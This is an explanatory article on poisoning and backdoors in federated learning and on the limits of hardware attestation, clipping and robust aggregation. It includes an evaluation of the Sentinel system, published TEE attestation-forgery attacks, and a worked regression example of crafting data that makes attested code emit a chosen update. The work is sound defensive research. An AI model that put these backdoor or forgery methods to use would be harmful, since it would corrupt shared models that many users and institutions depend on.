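# Combining hardware attestation with norm clipping and robust aggregation in federated learning

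## Federated learning, poisoning and attestation

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with the people or organisations that hold it. Each participant trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the resulting change to a central server. The server combines the changes into a new shared model and sends it out again. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the term at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, with phones in mind. The photos people take and the text they type make good training data, but much of it, including passwords, is too private to upload. Google later used the method in its Gboard keyboard and Apple in its QuickType keyboard, according to *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, a survey by Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019). The other standard case is hospitals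 that want a shared classifier for medical scans but cannot pool their patients' records.

In federated learning, the server never sees the training data, which protects privacy but weakens security because the server has little information with which to judge contributions. A participant can try to spoil the model or hide something in it. With hardware attestation, a processor can sign a statement of which training code it loaded, and the server can refuse contributions that arrive without one. The server can also shrink any contribution above a set size (norm clipping) or combine contributions using a rule that a few bad ones cannot easily distort (robust aggregation).

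### One training round

The participants are called clients, and training proceeds in rounds. At the start of a round the server picks the clients that will take part. Phones usually qualify only while they are idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi. The chosen clients download a training program and the current model, which is a long list of numbers, its parameters, written $w_t$ for round $t$. Each client then runs the program on its own data. The program takes a small batch of examples $b$, works out how the model's error $\ell$ on that batch depends on each parameter, and moves the parameters a little way in the direction that lowers the error:

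$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla \ell(w; b)$$

Here $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. After one or more passes through its data, client $i$ holds a changed model $w_i$. It sends the server the difference, $u_i = w_i - w_t$, which is its update. The server takes a weighted average of the $n$ updates it receives and adds the result to the old model:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{s_i}{s}\, u_i$$

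where $s_i$ is the number of training examples on client $i$ and $s$ is the total over all $n$ clients. McMahan and colleagues wrote the rule as an average of the clients' models, which comes to the same thing because the weights add up to one. They named it Federated Averaging.

Nothing in the formula limits the length of an update. Suppose that 100 clients have equal weights and one of them wants to push the model by some vector $v$. It can send $100v$, which adds exactly $v$ to whatever the other 99 contribute to the average. A client can also manipulate the weights by misreporting $s_i$, because the basic scheme relies on clients to report it truthfully.

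How much one dishonest client matters depends on the setting. Avent and colleagues estimate that in a typical phone deployment, the server draws 50 to 5,000 devices per round from a population of at least a million, and runs 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days. A given phone will probably take part once, if at all, so a single dishonest phone may have no effect. A group of hospitals or companies has perhaps 2 to 100 members, and most of them contribute to every round. One dishonest hospital among ten therefore supplies a tenth of every average, or more if it has more patients than the others, and it can adjust its attack as training goes on.

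### Poisoning

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines poisoning broadly as an adversarial attack on a machine-learning system during training. In federated learning, an attacker can do this in two ways.

In model poisoning, the client sends an update that the agreed training code did not produce. For example, a phone's owner might alter the keyboard app to upload a vector of their choosing. In data poisoning, the client leaves the code unchanged but alters the training data. A script might fill the phone's typing history with invented sentences, or a hospital might relabel scans of tumours as healthy. The training code still runs as designed and correctly computes an update from the bad data.

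Avent and colleagues point out in their survey that data poisoning is formally a special case of model poisoning, because whatever a client does to its data reaches the server as an altered update. A defence that stopped every harmful update would therefore also stop those that come from poisoned data. It is much less clear whether a defence against poisoned data would stop model poisoning. An attacker who can send any vector has more freedom than one who must find data that makes the training code produce that vector, but it is unclear how much more. Avent and colleagues conjectured that model poisoning is provably stronger but knew of no formal result. They also noted that many more clients may be able to supply bad data than to tamper with the software. Attestation can at best prevent the tampering, so it would add little protection if poisoned data can do nearly as much harm as a forged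 update.

Attackers also have different goals. An untargeted attack is meant to make the model worse overall, so that the keyboard suggests nonsense to everyone. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs the attacker has chosen, while ordinary accuracy stays normal. Avent and colleagues give the example of an attacker who adds a small visual mark to training images of green cars and labels them "bird". The model learns to connect the mark with the label, so the attacker can later get any green car classified as a bird by adding the mark to its picture. Some backdoors need no mark, and the model can learn to call all green cars birds. (NIST uses "backdoor" only for attacks with a trigger pattern and calls attacks on particular inputs "targeted"; here "backdoor" covers both.) On a keyboard, a backdoor might make one company's name the first suggestion after the words "my bank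 is" and change nothing else.

Untargeted attacks are usually easier to notice than backdoors because they lower the accuracy figures that operators monitor. NIST describes untargeted model poisoning as effective but usually dependent on controlling a large percentage of clients. A single malicious update, however, can sometimes plant a backdoor, though most backdoors fade if the malicious clients stop taking part. Average accuracy does not reveal a backdoor, because the model still does well on everything the operator thinks to test.

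Much of the theory of defence ignores these distinctions and assumes the worst case, in which malicious clients are Byzantine. A Byzantine client can send anything and collude with others; the term comes from research on faults in distributed computing. The number of malicious clients among the $n$ in a round is written $f$. A rule that withstands $f$ Byzantine clients also withstands $f$ clients with poisoned data, or $f$ broken phones. But the assumption may be more pessimistic than necessary. Avent and colleagues suggested that if attackers could only poison data, someone might design a better rule for that case.

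### Heterogeneity

Differences between honest clients make it harder to defend a model by examining updates. A lawyer and a teenager type different sentences, a children's hospital sees different scans from a cancer centre, and some clients have a hundred times as much data as others. Heterogeneity is the degree to which honest clients' data, and so their updates, differ from one another. Papers often call such data "non-IID", meaning that they are not independent draws from one common distribution. McMahan and colleagues allowed for heterogeneity from the start, including the case where a client's error on its own data is an arbitrarily bad guide to the error over everyone's.

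This makes poisoned updates hard to detect. An update that points in an unusual direction may come from an attacker or from the only hospital that treats a rare disease. Rejecting such updates keeps the model from learning about the disease, but accepting them allows an attacker to submit poisoned updates undetected.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats*, simulated 100 clients to test how differences in clients' data affect five existing defences that judge clients by their updates. Each client had images from all the classes in the first condition and from a random half of the classes in the second. All five defences did worse against backdoor attacks in the second condition, on both image collections tested. One of the defences, FLTrust, compares each update with one that the server computes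 on its own small clean dataset. Against FLTrust on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, one attack got its chosen label on 1.7% of the marked test images in the first condition and 28.3% in the second.

### Attestation

Hardware can provide evidence that does not depend on an update's values. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that isolates code and data from the rest of the machine, including the machine's owner. Common examples are Intel's SGX, AMD's SEV-SNP and Arm's TrustZone. A TEE is designed to keep the contents of a computation secret and prevent outsiders from interfering with it. It can also give a distant party evidence of which code it is running, which is called remote attestation.

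*RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, is a general description of attestation published by the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body. The attester is the device that must show its state. A verifier examines the evidence, and a relying party decides what to do with the verdict. In federated learning with attested clients, the phone is the attester, and the server is normally both verifier and relying party.

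The exchange depends on a signing key that ordinary software cannot read. Either the manufacturer places this key in the chip or the chip generates it. The manufacturer vouches for the matching public key, typically with a certificate. The steps are as follows.

1. The hardware computes a cryptographic hash of the code as loaded, together with its configuration and starting state. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if the input changes at all. This one is called the measurement, $M$.
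2. The verifier sends a nonce, a fresh random number that nobody could have predicted.
3. The hardware signs the measurement and the nonce together, along with any extra data $d$ that the protocol calls for. The result is often called a quote: $q = \mathrm{Sign}(M \,\|\, \text{nonce} \,\|\, d)$, where the bars mean that the items are joined end to end.
4. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, checks that the nonce is the one it sent, and compares $M$ with a reference value, the measurement it expects from the approved code.

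Each check prevents a different kind of cheating. A program that imitates the hardware cannot produce a valid signature because it lacks the key. A client that alters the training program before loading it gets a different measurement. A client that reuses an old quote fails the nonce check. A signed timestamp could replace the nonce, but many TEEs have no trusted clock of their own.

Attestation fails if an attacker extracts the signing key, because the attacker can then sign any measurement for any nonce and the forged evidence will verify. Even when the key is safe, attestation supports only a narrow claim. Birkholz and colleagues write of systems in a good state "for some value of 'good'", and the verifier sets that value when it chooses its reference. A matching measurement identifies a program, but people have to read the code to check that it does what its designers intended, as Rizzini,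 Esposito and colleagues note in *SoK*, a 2026 survey of verifiable federated learning. *RFC 9334* also distinguishes trustworthiness, a quality of the other system, from trust, a choice one makes about it. A server that averages an update because its attestation verified has chosen to trust the system that sent it, and needs some further reason to believe that the update is harmless.

### Attesting the client and attesting the server

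Either end of the connection can be the attester, and the two arrangements solve different problems.

Clients attest to the server to show that they trained as agreed. Avent and colleagues suggested in their survey that a phone might attest that it had computed its update correctly from pictures its own camera took. Zhang and colleagues built Sentinel, a system in which clients attest to their training. Training runs outside the TEE, while a recorder inside it logs the path the program takes through its code and how the program handles important variables such as the training data, parameters and loss. At the start of every round, the server sends each client a new nonce with the model. At the end, the client's TEE uses its key to sign a hash of the log, the update and the nonce, which ties the evidence to that update and round. The server checks the signature, compares the log with the path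 it expects, and averages only the updates that pass. On Raspberry Pi boards, training took about 9% to 20% longer with the recorder running, and the server could check a report in less than seven milliseconds.

When the server attests to the clients, the aim is to assure them that it will combine their updates as promised and will not inspect each one, because updates can leak information about the data behind them. *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (2025) uses an enclave, an isolated region on the server, as the trusted party, and clients check its signed evidence. Some systems use such an enclave for secure aggregation, in which the server can read the combined update but no individual one. Attesting the server does not show whether a client is honest, so an attested server that runs plain averaging will still include a poisoned update in the average.

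Much of the literature on TEEs in federated learning concerns only this second arrangement, which can easily mislead a reader interested in poisoning. Rizzini and colleagues examined 13 systems that offer checkable evidence, whether from hardware or from cryptographic proofs. Ten addressed whether the server had aggregated correctly, six whether clients had trained correctly, and only two whether the update came from a dataset the client had committed to beforehand. Of the six that use hardware, two cover the server alone, two the clients alone and two both. Covering the clients does not always require them to have TEEs. In one of the client-side systems, an enclave on the server repeats a sample of the clients' training and compares the results.

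Even if client attestation works flawlessly and the server knows that the approved code ran unmodified, an update can still be harmful because the client trained on bad data. Rizzini and colleagues state that poisoning with deliberately chosen samples remains possible even when a system verifies both the client's commitment to its dataset and the correctness of its training. The experiments on Sentinel did not test bad data fed to untouched code. No backdoor succeeded against Sentinel, but the attacks either diverted the program to a malicious optimiser (the routine that adjusts the parameters) or swapped the finished update for another. Norm clipping and robust aggregation do apply to poisoned data, since they act on an update wherever it came from. However, NIST warns that determined attackers can design updates to get past robust aggregation rules, and that clipping reduces the harm from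 model poisoning without removing it.

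## What an attestation proves about a client's update

Ideally, a server could verify that the agreed training code produced each update and that the training data was honest. No existing attestation shows both. Clients can offer evidence ranging from a signature on the message, which identifies the sender, to a signed record of the whole training run.

At a minimum, a server can require each client to sign its update with an ordinary cryptographic key. The signature shows who sent the update and that nobody changed it on the way, but the client may have invented the numbers. *SoK: When FL Clients Cannot Train* (Alkharsh, Abadi and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this problem on Raspberry Pi boards. The paper studied sensors, wearables and other devices that are too weak to train a model and hand the work to a stronger machine nearby. Authentication caught messages that someone had tampered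 with, but it gave no evidence that the stronger machine had done the agreed training. Of the 29 such systems they audited, only one fully showed that a result belonged to the current round and came from the prescribed work, and also used the outcome of the checks to decide whether to admit the result. Because "verified" is not a yes-or-no property, Alkharsh and colleagues want designers to name the relations that a check establishes.

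### Load-time attestation

A hardware quote gives the server more evidence than a signature does, because a client normally has to load the approved program to get a quote for it. The quote's limits depend on when the hardware takes the measurement $M$ and what $M$ includes. Rizzini and colleagues point out that ordinary TEE attestation covers the code at load time. If the training program has a bug, say in the routine that opens image files, an attacker may be able to take control of the program while it runs without changing $M$.

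The approved program may also do only part of the training. Training a neural network takes a lot of memory and processing power, and many designs run most of it outside the TEE. In SecureFL, one of the systems that Rizzini and colleagues surveyed, only the last layers of the model train inside TrustZone. Ordinary software on the device computes the rest, and a quote for the protected part provides no evidence about that software.

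Then there is the link between the program and the update. Suppose that the quote contains only $M$ and the server's nonce. A client could load the approved program, collect a valid quote, throw away the program's output and send a different vector. To prevent this, the program has to put a hash of its own output in the quote's extra data field:

$$q_i = \mathrm{Sign}(M \,\|\, \text{nonce} \,\|\, H(u_i))$$

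The server hashes the update it received and compares the result with the hash in the quote. The program must compute $H(u_i)$ inside the TEE, because otherwise software outside the TEE could supply the hash of any vector.

A load-time attestation is strong evidence that the approved program produced $u_i$ in this round if all training happens inside the TEE, the program has no exploitable bug, and the quote includes the hash of the output. It is not evidence about the training data, because the program usually has to accept that data from the owner of the machine.

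### Phone attestation services

App developers generally cannot install their own code in a phone's TEE, because the manufacturer controls what runs there. They rely instead on the phone platform's built-in services to attest a device and an app.

In Android key attestation, an app asks the phone's secure hardware for a new signing key, and the hardware creates the key and returns a certificate that traces back to Google. The certificate describes the phone's state, including whether the bootloader (the software that starts the operating system) is locked, whether the operating system passed its start-up check, and how recent the security patches are. It also names the app, but the secure hardware only copies that name from Android, so the name is no more trustworthy than the operating system.

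Play Integrity returns a verdict from Google's servers on whether the app matches a version that Google Play distributes, whether the device passes Google's checks and whether the user's account obtained the app from Play. Apple's App Attest creates a key in the Secure Enclave, a separate security processor in the phone. Apple certifies that the key belongs to a genuine copy of a particular app on genuine Apple hardware, and the app then signs its requests with the key.

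An app can use any of these services to tie a hash of its update to the evidence, much as a TEE program does with the extra data field. The signature shows that the app, or something in control of the app, asked for a signature on that hash. It does not show how the app produced the update, because none of the services observes the training. If an attacker exploits a flaw in Android after start-up, the facts about start-up in the key's certificate stay the same. Poisoning the data takes even less skill. Someone who types invented sentences into the genuine keyboard on an unmodified phone passes every check, because the services check the phone and the app but not the typing history.

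### Four claims about an update

Rizzini and colleagues distinguish four claims that a client might try to prove. They start from a public record of each round, which includes the current model $w_t$, a round identifier and the agreed specification $S$. The specification fixes details such as the model's architecture, the loss, the optimiser and the number of passes through the data. Each client also has a public handle $h_i$ for its dataset, such as a commitment, which is a hash that fixes the dataset without revealing it.

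- **Data binding:** the dataset $D_i$ behind the update is consistent with the handle $h_i$ that the client published earlier.
- **Correct training:** the update is what the agreed procedure gives when it starts from the current model, $u_i = \mathrm{Train}_S(w_t, D_i)$, on data consistent with $h_i$.
- **Update admissibility:** the update satisfies a stated rule, for example that its length is at most $C$, written $\lVert u_i \rVert \le C$.
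- **Uniqueness:** the evidence belongs to this round and this starting model, so that a client cannot submit old evidence again without detection.

For each claim, Rizzini and colleagues counted how many of their 13 systems supported it, gave it a rough score for ease of implementation (5 is the easiest), and listed the attacks it helps to prevent.

| Claim | Systems, of 13 | Ease, of 5 | Attacks it hinders |
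|---|---|---|---|
| Data binding | 2 | 4 | Training on data outside the declared policy |
| Correct training | 6 | 1 | Model poisoning; free-riding (sending an update without doing the work) |
| Update admissibility | 5 | 3 | Model poisoning; free-riding |
| Uniqueness | 1 | 5 | Replay of old updates |

The count for uniqueness looks low, because elsewhere in the survey Rizzini and colleagues describe the same property in Sentinel, which exposes replays by issuing a fresh challenge each round. The name can also mislead, since one person can still enroll as 50 clients even though no client can use the same piece of evidence twice. None of the 13 systems fully solves this problem, known as a sybil attack. Rizzini and colleagues suggest adding attested identities, quotas or an agreement among known organisations to robust aggregation.

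Correct training and update admissibility may sound like a stronger and a weaker version of one claim, but in general neither implies the other. A client can satisfy a length limit without training at all. It draws a random vector, or takes the difference between the current model and one with a backdoor, and shrinks it until its length is $C$. In the other direction, correct training can produce a very long update. If the program takes $K$ steps with learning rate $\eta$, and $g_k$ is the gradient at step $k$, then

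$$u_i = -\eta \sum_{k=1}^{K} g_k, \qquad \lVert u_i \rVert \le \eta \sum_{k=1}^{K} \lVert g_k \rVert$$

With $\eta = 0.01$, 500 steps and gradients of length 2, an update can have length up to 10. An honest client could therefore exceed a limit of $C = 5$, most likely because its data are unlike the other clients' and keep pulling the model in one direction.

If the agreed program ends by clipping the update to length $C$, evidence that the client trained correctly is also evidence that the update's length is admissible. But if the attestation is false, the server has no assurance about the length either, unless it measures the update itself or the client supplies a separate cryptographic proof of the bound.

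Evidence of data binding and correct training together shows the server that the agreed procedure produced $u_i$ from the dataset the client registered. Without data binding, the client could try several datasets after seeing the current model and pick the one that does the most damage.

A client could still have registered poisoned data. Let $D'$ be a hospital's scans with the tumours relabelled as healthy. The hospital publishes the handle for $D'$, runs the approved program and sends $u' = \mathrm{Train}_S(w_t, D')$. The handle matches and the training is correct, so both claims are true. This is why Rizzini and colleagues hold that poisoning can survive both checks, and they list breaches of data policy as the only attacks that data binding prevents.

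A client could in principle send a cryptographic proof that it trained correctly, which the server could check without trusting the client's hardware. Such proofs are still too slow for most uses. Rizzini and colleagues cite reported times of 6 to 22 minutes to prove a single training step on a mid-sized image network, and a client may take hundreds of steps in a round. This is why correct training has a low ease score and why designers turn to hardware. A cryptographic proof would also leave the poisoned scans in the training data, because, like attestation, it establishes only that the client trained correctly.

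### Sentinel and evidence about the training run

Sentinel, by Zhang and colleagues, goes further than load-time attestation by collecting evidence while the training program runs. It is intended for military equipment such as drones and remote sensors. The attacker in its threat model exploits a software flaw to take over an honest owner's device.

The operator first adds instructions to the training program that report its control flow, the path it takes through its code, to the recorder in the device's TEE. The recorder logs each jump, function call, return and conditional branch. Many earlier schemes compress this path into a hash. Zhang and colleagues found it practical to keep the path itself because training repeats a short and predictable sequence of operations. Keeping the path also lets the server stop checking at the first deviation from the expected path.

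The recorder also follows two groups of variables. Some should stay constant throughout, namely settings such as the learning rate and batch size, along with the loaded dataset. The program marks these read-only before training begins. Others have to change, including the parameters, gradients and loss, and for these the recorder logs which instructions changed them. The signature at the end of the round covers both records:

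$$\sigma_i = \mathrm{Sign}\big(H(\mathit{CF}_i,\ \mathit{CV}_i,\ u_i,\ \mathit{ch}_i)\big)$$

where $\mathit{CF}_i$ is the control-flow record, $\mathit{CV}_i$ the record of the variables and $\mathit{ch}_i$ the server's challenge for the round.

Besides checking the signature and the path, the server confirms that the constant variables stayed constant and that the others changed only in legitimate ways. Only an optimiser step may change the parameters, for instance, and gradients must come from backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing them. The server then takes a plain average of the contributions that pass:

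$$w_{t+1} = \frac{1}{|V|} \sum_{i \in V} w_i$$

where $V$ is the set of clients that passed and $w_i$ is client $i$'s trained model. Zhang and colleagues write at one point that Sentinel "integrates robust aggregation", but the rule that they define neither clips nor trims anything.

Zhang and colleagues tested the system with 100 clients over 30 rounds. Each client trained for five passes through its data per round, on either CIFAR-10 or FMNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. They ran backdoor and untargeted versions of both attacks, the diverted program and the replaced update. They do not state how many clients were malicious, so the severity of the attacks is hard to judge.

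For comparison, they ran the same attacks against plain averaging, FLTrust and four other defences based on the updates' values. Krum keeps the single update closest to its neighbours. The median and the trimmed mean treat each coordinate separately, and Bulyan combines Krum-style selection with trimming. The table gives the backdoor results on CIFAR-10 when each client had only half of the classes. Accuracy is the share of ordinary test images the model classified correctly, and success is the share of marked images it gave the attacker's label.

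| Method | Diverted program: accuracy (%) | Success (%) | Replaced update: accuracy (%) | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 63.5 | 38.5 | 63.2 | 67.8 |
| Krum | 45.0 | 99.9 | 45.5 | 99.9 |
| Median | 63.0 | 59.5 | 63.0 | 93.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 63.0 | 44.0 | 62.8 | 69.0 |
| Bulyan | 62.5 | 76.0 | 62.0 | 95.0 |
| FLTrust | 64.0 | 28.3 | 63.2 | 26.5 |
| Sentinel | 64.5 | 0.0 | 63.0 | 0.0 |

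The attacker's success rate against Sentinel was 0% in all eight backdoor tests, across both datasets and both ways of dividing the data. This is good evidence that the checks catch these two kinds of tampering. The exact zero is a little surprising, though, because a model with 64.5% accuracy gets 35.5% of images wrong, and if those errors fell evenly on the nine wrong labels, about 4% of images would get the attacker's label by accident. Zhang and colleagues do not explain how they dealt with these accidental matches.

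The comparison with the other defences is weaker evidence. In all eight backdoor tests, Krum, the median and Bulyan did worse than plain averaging, and the trimmed mean did worse in seven. This is probably because the attacks build on Krum-Backdoor, which targets Krum. The results show that an attacker who plans for a defence can make it perform worse than plain averaging, but they are weak evidence of how these rules perform against other attacks.

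Krum's reported 88.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under untargeted attack should not be relied on, because no other method in that test did better than 69%. Its 84% accuracy when clients had half the classes is just as implausible. Krum's accuracies on FMNIST in the same test were 88.3% and 85.5%, so a copying error is possible. Zhang and colleagues also claim that Sentinel had the highest accuracy under untargeted attacks, but the median and Bulyan scored slightly higher than Sentinel against both attacks when every CIFAR-10 client had images from all the classes.

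The evidence adds moderate overhead. The slowdown ranged from 9% for a text classifier to 20% for MobileNetV3, an image network for mobile devices, which took 18.2 seconds instead of 15.2 to process 256 images. Memory use rose by less than 1%, and the reports were between 2 and 119 kilobytes in size.

Sentinel's design supports a much narrower claim about data poisoning than Zhang and colleagues make. They say that it mitigates data poisoning as well as model poisoning, and they define data poisoning as the use of "carefully crafted datasets". Sentinel makes the dataset read-only once the program has loaded it, so it should catch an intruder who alters examples in memory during training. It does not catch a client that alters the files before the program loads them. The server could detect that change only if it had information about what the data should be, and in federated learning it does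 not.

Zhang and colleagues call the attack that replaces the finished update "data-only", a term easily confused with data poisoning. It comes from software security, where it means an attack that corrupts values in memory without diverting the program's control flow. If a client in the experiments had fed bad examples to unmodified code, every check should have passed, and its update would have entered the average with the same weight as any other. VerifiableFL, another attestation system, adds commitments to the dataset, but a client can still commit to bad data.

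Sentinel also makes assumptions about who controls the device. The recorder depends on the added instructions and on the privileged software that protects them, and Zhang and colleagues trust both. They also exclude physical attacks, although they suggest that the recorder may detect some of them as odd behaviour. These assumptions suit a drone whose owner wants it to work properly, but they don't cover a phone owner who has replaced the operating system or a hospital technician with full control of a server.

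### Forged attestations

We have assumed so far that a valid signature comes from a working TEE. Three attacks published in September and October 2025, WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, showed that this assumption can be false when the attacker has physical access to the machine. Intel (2025) acknowledged that WireTap and Battering RAM can expose the attestation keys of its SGX technology.

TEE.fail extended the problem to newer servers. Chuang, Seto and colleagues, who summarise their attack in *Poster: TEE.fail* (2026), extracted a key from Intel machines with the top trust rating, "UpToDate", and could then sign any report they liked for software running without TEE protection. On AMD machines, they extracted signing keys from a program running inside a protected virtual machine. This breaks the promise of secrecy but is not the same as forging AMD's attestation.

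Cost is no longer much of an obstacle. An earlier study put the equipment for this kind of attack at about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues spent less than $1,000. The forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, reports that TEE.fail takes about 15 minutes. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, puts it at three minutes and adds that the attacker must also compromise the operating system's kernel. The owner of a server usually controls the kernel already.

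Neither Intel nor AMD treats the physical attacks as a flaw to fix. Intel said that its memory encryption is not meant to protect against them and that it did not plan to issue a CVE, the standard public identifier for a vulnerability. It repeated the position in *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD called the attacks out of scope and planned no fixes, both for Battering RAM, in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025), and for TEE.fail, in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). A flaw that is out of scope can still be repaired, and in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* AMD issued fixes for a different one that also requires physical access. For TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot correct the memory encryption on existing processors with an update, so they expect such attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

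More attacks followed in 2026. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) described another cheap physical attack, which interferes with protected virtual machines on both Intel and AMD processors and can forge attestation reports for Intel's TDX. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with Fabricked* describes an attack that lets a malicious host forge AMD attestation reports using software alone and, according to its discoverers, works every time. AMD listed fixes for the underlying flaw in *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration*. In September 2026, XCA's *Mior* presented another software-only attack that forges valid AMD reports.

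Once a fix exists for a software flaw, a server can reject machines that have not installed it, because attestation evidence normally includes the firmware version. This does not work against TEE.fail, where the compromised machines had the highest rating available.

These attacks matter more to a federated learning operator than to a company that rents machines in a guarded data centre, because a dishonest client may own the machine it trains on. In a group of hospitals, for example, each member may train on a server in its own building, so a dishonest member has physical access, the administrator's password and as much time as it needs. If it forges an attestation, it can send any vector, not just those the training code can produce from bad data. The 2025 attacks and DDRop concern server processors, so they do not show that anyone can forge a phone's attestation in the same way, but a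 phone's owner also has physical access to the device.

The usual remedy is to establish where the machine is. Intel advises anyone relying on an attestation to find out how well the platform is physically protected. Chuang and colleagues report that operators have begun checking that a machine is in a secure cloud facility, or admitting only processors on an approved list. An ordinary attestation does not show where the machine is. *Physical integrity* explains that anyone can run Google's published firmware on their own Intel machine and get an attestation that looks exactly like one from a Google data centre. Intel has designed a signed statement of who controls a given processor, but it had not released the tools when that post appeared.

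Attested TLS, a protocol that combines attestation with an encrypted connection, has a related weakness. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tried seven ways of tying the evidence to the connection. None prevented an attacker from diverting a client to a compromised machine while the client believed it had verified the right one. In federated learning, this mainly threatens clients that check the server before sending it their updates.

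Location checks can work if every hospital trains on a machine that a cloud company guards. If the hospitals train on their own premises, a statement of who controls the processor would name the hospital, the party under suspicion. Intel's quotes identify the individual processor, so the server can still prevent an attacker from using one stolen key to attest a thousand fake hospitals by accepting only one client per processor. The dishonest hospital can still contribute one update to the average, and its attestation looks the same as everyone else's.

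## How unmodified code can produce a poisoned update

An attested attacker is a malicious client whose attestation is genuine. It has to produce its update by running the agreed training code, so it controls the update mainly by choosing the training data, whereas an attacker with a forged attestation can send any vector. Attestation protects the model from an attested attacker only to the extent that the code cannot be made to output harmful updates.

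Researchers disagree about how much protection that is. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) describes model poisoning as the stronger attack because the updates need not come from ordinary training. *XFED* (2026) calls data poisoning minimally effective at lowering a shared model's accuracy. *OPFL* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) is more cautious. It describes a system in which a committee repeats randomly chosen training steps, using cryptography that hides the client's data from the committee members. The paper states that this does not stop a client that trains faithfully on poisoned data. In its tests, the system caught every client that flipped labels, presumably because those clients had already committed to the original labels. A client that flips its labels before committing to them would pass.

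### The reachable set

Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the collection of all datasets that the agreed program accepts. The reachable set in round $t$ is

$$R_t = \{\, \mathrm{Train}_S(w_t, D) : D \in \mathcal{D} \,\}$$

The set $R_t$ contains every update that the program can output for some dataset, starting from the current model. If the program makes random choices, such as the order of the examples, the set includes the result of each possible choice. An attested attacker can send only updates in $R_t$. Honest updates are in $R_t$ too, so membership in the set is not evidence of good data.

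*SoK: Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2025) lists attacks that change the number of passes through the data, the learning rate or the loss, and others that add noise to the finished update or flip its sign. An attacker whose training code is attested cannot do any of this directly, but may still be able to find data from which the unmodified code computes the same update.

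The size of $R_t$ depends partly on how many training steps the program takes. If the program makes five passes through the data in batches of 64, a client with 640 examples takes 50 steps and a client with 6,400 takes 500. A client can therefore produce an update with a larger norm by supplying more data, unless the program fixes the number of steps. The set also depends on which inputs the program accepts.

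### A worked example: linear regression

Linear regression predicts a number $y$ from a list of inputs $x$. The prediction is $w \cdot x$, the sum of each input multiplied by its parameter. With the usual squared loss, one example gives

$$\ell = \tfrac{1}{2}(w \cdot x - y)^2, \qquad \nabla_w \ell = (w \cdot x - y)\,x$$

The bracketed term is the prediction error, a single number, so the gradient is always a multiple of $x$. An attacker can set the gradient's direction with $x$ and its length with $y$.

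Suppose the current model is $w = (1, 2)$ and the attacker wants the gradient $(3, 4)$, which has length 5. The attacker chooses the input $x = (0.6, 0.8)$, which has the same direction and length 1. The model predicts $0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2$, so the label $y = -2.8$ gives an error of 5 and a gradient of $5 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4)$. If the program takes one step with learning rate 0.1, it outputs $(-0.3, -0.4)$, the same update the attacker would have entered directly.

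The same recipe works for any gradient $g$ other than zero:

$$x = \frac{g}{\lVert g \rVert}, \qquad y = w \cdot x - \lVert g \rVert$$

If the program accepts arbitrary numbers as input data, a single example can produce any single-step update, so attestation rules out none of these updates. *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023) proves the corresponding result for poisoning a centrally trained regression model.

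A client can carry out some of the forbidden manipulations by changing its labels instead. Replacing each label $y$ with $2\,w \cdot x - y$ reverses the sign of every error, and so of the whole gradient. Changing each label to make its error 100 times as large multiplies the gradient by 100, as a client would do to outweigh 99 others in a plain average.

Limits on the training examples shrink the set of gradients the attacker can produce. Suppose the program rejects labels outside the range from $-1$ to $1$ and inputs longer than 1. The attacker's best example in the direction of $(3, 4)$ is then $x = (0.6, 0.8)$ with $y = -1$. The error is $2.2 + 1 = 3.2$, so the gradient has length 3.2 instead of 5, and averaging over several examples cannot make it longer in that direction. Both limits are necessary. If the program checks only the labels, the attacker can lengthen the input to about $(0.778,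 1.038)$, keep $y = -1$, and get $(3, 4)$ again. The maximum length also depends on the model's weights, and for $w = (0, 0)$ it would be 1.

The loss function also limits which updates an attacker can produce. Lu and colleagues show that in logistic regression, which sorts examples into two classes, the average gradient $g$ satisfies $w \cdot g \ge -0.28$ whatever the data, where $w$ is the model's weight vector. Training moves the model by $-\eta g$, so one step can strengthen the model in its current direction only slightly, because examples that it already classifies correctly and confidently produce almost no gradient. Examples that it gets badly wrong produce large gradients, so a step can weaken or reverse the model as much as the attacker likes. The restriction therefore does little to hinder an attacker who wants to ruin the classifier.

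### When poisoned data can match any gradient attack

In a gradient attack, a client sends whatever vector it chooses and can adapt it to what happens during training. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) proved in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* that, for one family of learning systems, data poisoning and gradient attacks can reach the same final models, even though gradient attacks look more harmful because they are adaptive.

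The family is personalised federated learning. Each client $i$ has its own model $\theta_i$, and all the clients share a global model $\rho$. Training looks for the models that minimise

$$\sum_i \mathcal{L}_i(\theta_i, D_i) + \sum_i \mathcal{R}(\rho, \theta_i)$$

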